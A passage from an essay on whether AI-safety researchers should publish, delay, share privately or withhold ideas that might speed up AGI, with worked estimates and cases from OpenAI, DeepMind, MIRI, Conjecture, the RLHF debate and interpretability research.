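Doubling any of the three figures doubles the result, so the result usually depends most on the share of progress, which varies most between ideas. Most papers probably contribute less than a thousandth of the field's progress, while the transformer may account for most of the gains from better algorithms in its decade.

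Researchers seldom know in advance whether an idea is exceptional. If an idea has a 99 percent chance of a 0.1 percent share and a 1 percent chance of a 20 percent share, the expected acceleration is about six and a half hours, two-thirds of which comes from the unlikely case. So it makes more sense to look for signs that a result is exceptional, such as a gain that grows with computing power, than to guard every result equally.

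The formula overstates the effect if the leading developer already has the idea, or if a shortage of chips is holding the field back. It understates the effect if the idea opens a new line of research that nobody foresaw.

### What publication gives in return

Safety researchers can use a published idea too, and the same formula gives a rough estimate of the time it saves them. There are fewer of them, so they might need two years to find the idea themselves. If they have an 80 percent chance of using it and it supplies 10 percent of the progress they need, publication brings their work forward by about 58 days. Publication also brings AGI forward by 18 days, so the net gain is 40 days. If the idea supplies only 1 percent of the progress they need, they gain about six days, and the net loss is twelve days.

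The benefits of outside scrutiny and credibility are harder to measure in days. Other researchers may find a mistake in a safety method before a company relies on it, and an author with published results finds it easier to recruit colleagues, raise money and advise governments. These benefits might justify publishing an idea that brings AGI forward by a day or two, but they would have to be very large to justify publishing one that brings it forward by months.

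### GPT-2, GPT-3 and Gopher

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only its smallest version. It feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam, and it wanted time to study the risk. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Two graduate students at Brown University had already released their own version of the full model in August, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, and Nvidia had announced a model more than five times as large that same month. OpenAI had withheld the weights but published the method, so the staged release probably had almost no effect on when AGI arrives. Headlines about an AI too dangerous to release may have drawn developers' attention to the model.

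OpenAI later delayed its GPT-3 paper by about four months, and DeepMind delayed its Gopher paper by about nine. Such a delay shortens the time in which rivals benefit from a paper before they would have rediscovered its ideas themselves. In the worked example, publishing four months late cuts that time to two months, so the 18 days fall to 6. If rediscovery would take 18 months, the same delay saves 12 of the 55 days.

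The delay in publishing GPT-3 probably affected rivals more than the delay in publishing Gopher. GPT-3's results later pushed other laboratories towards larger models, so the four-month delay may have held some of them back for nearly that long, while OpenAI could already use the results. By the time DeepMind finished Gopher, rivals knew from GPT-3 what such a model could do. Keeping Gopher secret mainly hid that OpenAI had a close competitor, which may have eased the race slightly but also left governments and the public with an outdated view of the race.

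### Secrecy at MIRI and Conjecture

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, tried a much broader policy. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, its director, Nate Soares, announced that the institute would keep most new results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them.

Soares argued that nobody can easily predict where a basic insight will lead. Some insights resemble interval arithmetic, which puts upper and lower bounds on a calculation's result. This makes the answer more trustworthy without making the computer any faster, so publishing that kind of insight is safe. Others resemble probability theory, which helped people invent programs that can recognise a cat in a photograph. It may take five or ten years to find out which kind an insight is.

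MIRI also expected secrecy to speed up its own work. Its researchers had noticed that they avoided whole areas of thought for fear of helping AI developers, and that they thought more freely in closed meetings. MIRI accepted that secrecy would hurt recruitment, fundraising and outside feedback, but still expected a large net gain.

The gain didn't come, and in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) Soares wrote that the research he had been most excited about had "largely failed", partly because it was moving too slowly. He didn't know whether to blame the institute's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, and he didn't mention secrecy as a possible cause. Outsiders couldn't help find the cause because they hadn't seen the work. If the ideas were as far from working as Soares thought, developers could have done little with them, and hiding them hardly delayed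 AGI.

MIRI has since turned from secrecy to persuasion. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named public communication and policy change as the institute's new top priority, because MIRI had lost hope of solving the technical problem in time and gained some hope of an agreement between governments. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would limit large training runs, track AI chips and restrict some research. The draft cites American limits on publishing nuclear research as a precedent, and concedes that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet. A treaty would bind everyone, not just restrict MIRI's own results as its secrecy did, but campaigning for one carries the usual risk of advertising AGI.

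Conjecture, a London AI-safety company led by Connor Leahy, published its *Internal Infohazard Policy* in July 2022. The policy divides projects into secret ones, which only named people may know about, private ones, which staff may share with chosen groups, and public ones. Any new project that might conceivably improve AI's capabilities should start as secret. Staff may not even reveal that the company uses a published technique to train models faster, since that would draw attention to the technique.

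The company's main argument is that a secret gets much harder to keep as more people know it. If each of 30 people has a 95 percent chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is only 21 percent, compared with 77 percent for five people. The calculation assumes that people leak independently, but it explains why Conjecture limited secrets to those who needed them, even among its own staff. Outsiders can't tell how well the policy worked, because they can't distinguish an important secret that the company kept from one that would never have mattered. Leahy, like MIRI's leaders, has since campaigned publicly for limits on AI.

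### The most optimistic person decides

Leahy had faced a similar decision as a student. In 2019 he said he had reproduced GPT-2 and would release it, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI's staff and others. The Brown students released their version two months later, so his restraint made little difference.

Bostrom and his colleagues Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each release an idea on their own, the one who most favours releasing it decides for everyone. Suppose publication would do more harm than good, and each person who has the idea has an independent 10 percent chance of mistakenly thinking otherwise. The chance of publication rises from 10 percent with one person to 41 percent with five and 65 percent with ten, even though they all mean well and each is usually right.

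One remedy is for the people who have the idea to compare their judgements and follow the majority. With five people, the chance that at least three make the mistake is below 1 percent. This works less well if they all read the same forums and make the same errors. It also can't bind someone who never joins the discussion, as physicists found when Joliot-Curie's team published its fission results in 1939.

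Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem. If publication would do more good than harm and each of five people has a 10 percent chance of wrongly opposing it, requiring unanimity blocks it 41 percent of the time. Conjecture has a similar policy, under which a private project becomes public only if all its members and a strong majority of outside advisers agree. That is reasonable for a result that could bring AGI forward by months, but it would hold back too much ordinary safety research.

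### Research on human feedback

At OpenAI, Paul Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI on people's judgements. He wanted to make AI do what people intend, but OpenAI also used RLHF to train ChatGPT. Some people in the AI-safety movement therefore think the research sped up AGI more than it helped safety.

Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) defends developing RLHF. Christiano argued that researchers need to solve the simple version of a problem before they can study the harder ones, and that later safety proposals, such as using AI to help people judge complicated answers, rely on the same techniques. He also argued that companies would have adopted RLHF eventually, and that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. A delay, in his view, would have created an overhang, with people underestimating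 AI for longer and then investing more abruptly. He made a "wild guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

A critic replied that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and that most of its success came from RLHF. Christiano gave more credit to its free and simple interface and to the public's surprise at how good language models had become. The two disagreed less than they had first thought. The critic estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was 2 to 5 percent. Christiano thought an increase of that size might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that cancelling ChatGPT's release would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

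The earlier formula for spending that doubles every year gives a similar acceleration of 10 to 26 days for a permanent increase of 2 to 5 percent. But the critic thought money drawn in by ChatGPT was three to five times as likely to speed up AGI as other AI investment. If so, the acceleration would be one to four months.

The evidence on how much ChatGPT depended on RLHF is mixed. Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted and threatened some users in February 2023, and participants in the discussion believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If they were right, RLHF was important for making a chatbot that companies could sell. But others pointed to Character.AI, which seemed to please its users mainly through prompts and training on examples of dialogue.

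Later events support parts of both arguments. All the leading developers now use some form of feedback training, which makes it more likely that they would have found it without Christiano. He also wrote that RLHF didn't seem to increase the abilities most relevant to risk, but in 2025 DeepSeek taught R1 to reason with an algorithm adapted from one that OpenAI had used for RLHF. The connection is loose, since much of that training used automatic checks instead of human judgements. Still, working out how to train language models by reinforcement may have contributed more to AGI than making chatbots polite did.

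The published work may also have helped Christiano influence policy. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, a job he would have been less likely to get if he had kept all his research secret.

### Publishing interpretability research

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal calculations produce its answers. It might reveal whether a model is deceiving people, but someone who understands a network may also see how to improve it. In late 2022, for example, the designers of H3, a proposed alternative to the transformer, drew on Anthropic's study of induction heads. These are parts of a transformer that find an earlier appearance of a word and copy what followed it.

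Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan wrote *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023) partly in response to H3. They recommend publishing most interpretability research, because safety research needs many people to build on each other's results. If work could greatly improve capabilities, they would first share it with a few trusted people. They also suspect that better interpretability tools will be more useful for both safety and capabilities, so the lack of harm so far may only mean that the tools are still weak.

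Researchers quoted in the article disagree. Soares wants a large community whose members share freely with each other, publish nothing outside the group and promise not to use the results to improve capabilities. Stephen Casper suggests that if work is too dangerous to publish, it may often be better not to do it at all. Neel Nanda worries that caution will paralyse newcomers, whose first projects are very unlikely to produce an important advance.

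Secrecy would do particular harm if interpretability tools improve through use. One writer quoted in the comments compares them to the open-source software for training neural networks, which thousands of people have corrected and extended. That writer would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could look inside their models in five years. Six months is a large speedup, about ten times the 18 days in the worked example, so the argument depends on the tools making AI safer.

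Chan later played down the H3 case. In a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, he wrote that he knew of no real advance in capabilities that had come from interpretability and still worked at larger scale. He added that a single lasting advance could matter a great deal, so the lack of known examples is only weak reassurance.

Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, is more impressed by interpretability's practical results. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he credits detailed study of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates words to each other, with "numerous fundamental improvements". He wants researchers to look for methods that turn analysis directly into better models. Potts offers this as a defence of the field, but if his programme succeeds, developers will be more likely to use each new result, and the case for showing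 the most powerful results privately first will be stronger than it was in 2023.

### What secrecy costs everyone else

Governments can't prepare for abilities they don't know about. *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* (Bengio and Stix, 2025) calls private development inside AI companies a serious threat to society. A company that hides an important method can usually keep using it, so secrecy slows its rivals and critics more than it slows the company. If the method is important enough, a few people could gain a great deal of power before anyone else can object.

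Secrecy can also delay defenders more than attackers. Commey models this for the release of AI models in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). In the baseline, well-equipped attackers need about 1.05 years on average to get a substitute for a withheld model, by stealing it, copying it or building their own. Defenders with fewer resources need about 1.43 years. After one year, 61 percent of these attackers would have a substitute, compared with 50 percent of these defenders, so releasing the model at the start would have given new access to a larger share of the defenders.

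These rates are assumptions, and Commey doesn't conclude that release is always better. Amateur attackers, who can't steal or build a model, gain most from a release, and nobody can recall the files afterwards. But Commey's reasoning also applies to ideas. If a training method were withheld, OpenAI or Google might rediscover it in six months, while a university group studying its dangers might need two years.

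Giving defenders early access helps only if they put protection in place before attackers find another route. If that takes defenders six months on average, a six-month head start is enough only about half the time, assuming the model's baseline rate for attackers.

Automated research could change the balance again. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that AI systems able to generate knowledge quickly may make the spread of dangerous information irreversible. It also accepts that restricting access concentrates power, and that wide access may help people find countermeasures sooner. The same systems would probably shorten rediscovery delays. If the delay fell from six months to six weeks, secrecy in the worked example would save fewer than five days, but safety researchers would still lack the idea unless their AI systems were as good as the leading companies'.

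### Publish, delay, share or stay silent

The table compares four choices for the example idea, assuming that AI developers would rediscover it in six months and safety researchers in two years. For limited sharing, the calculation assumes that the author tells five people, each 95 percent likely to keep the secret. It also assumes that any leak happens at once and that the chance of safety researchers using the idea falls from 80 to 30 percent. The last column shows the result for an idea that helps safety research only a tenth as much.

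| Choice | AGI sooner by | Safety work sooner by | Net gain in time | Net gain if the idea helps safety less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 18 days | 58 days | 40 days | −12 days |
| Publish after four months | 6 days | 49 days | 43 days | −1 day |
| Tell five people | 4 days | 22 days | 18 days | −2 days |
| Tell no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three-day difference between publishing at once and waiting is much smaller than the uncertainty in the assumptions. The idea's usefulness to safety research matters more. Silence is the worst choice if the idea is very useful to that research, and the best if it mainly helps developers build stronger models. The last row also assumes that the author doesn't work for a company that will use the idea itself.

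Authors can also publish part of an idea. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, argues that papers and data are less dangerous to share than code, because others find it hard to rebuild a system from a description. She suggests that a developer could release the code that defines an AI's objective but withhold the code that makes the AI good at achieving it. Outsiders could then check the system's objective without being able to build the system.

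Recent proposals favour this kind of compromise. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) supported publishing general findings about risks and giving the details to trusted technical bodies. They also suggested legal protection for companies that disclose problems early. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) would let researchers show sensitive material to approved outsiders who repeat the experiment. Researchers who can't do that yet would register the restriction and the reason for it, then release the material when the risk falls.

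However, a public register could give away too much. The examples of GPT-3 and o1 suggest that leading laboratories gain most from learning that a method works, and they would learn almost as much from a notice that someone is withholding a powerful training method. Researchers could safely register many safety results in public, but a confidential register open only to a trusted body would be safer for an idea that might bring AGI forward by months.
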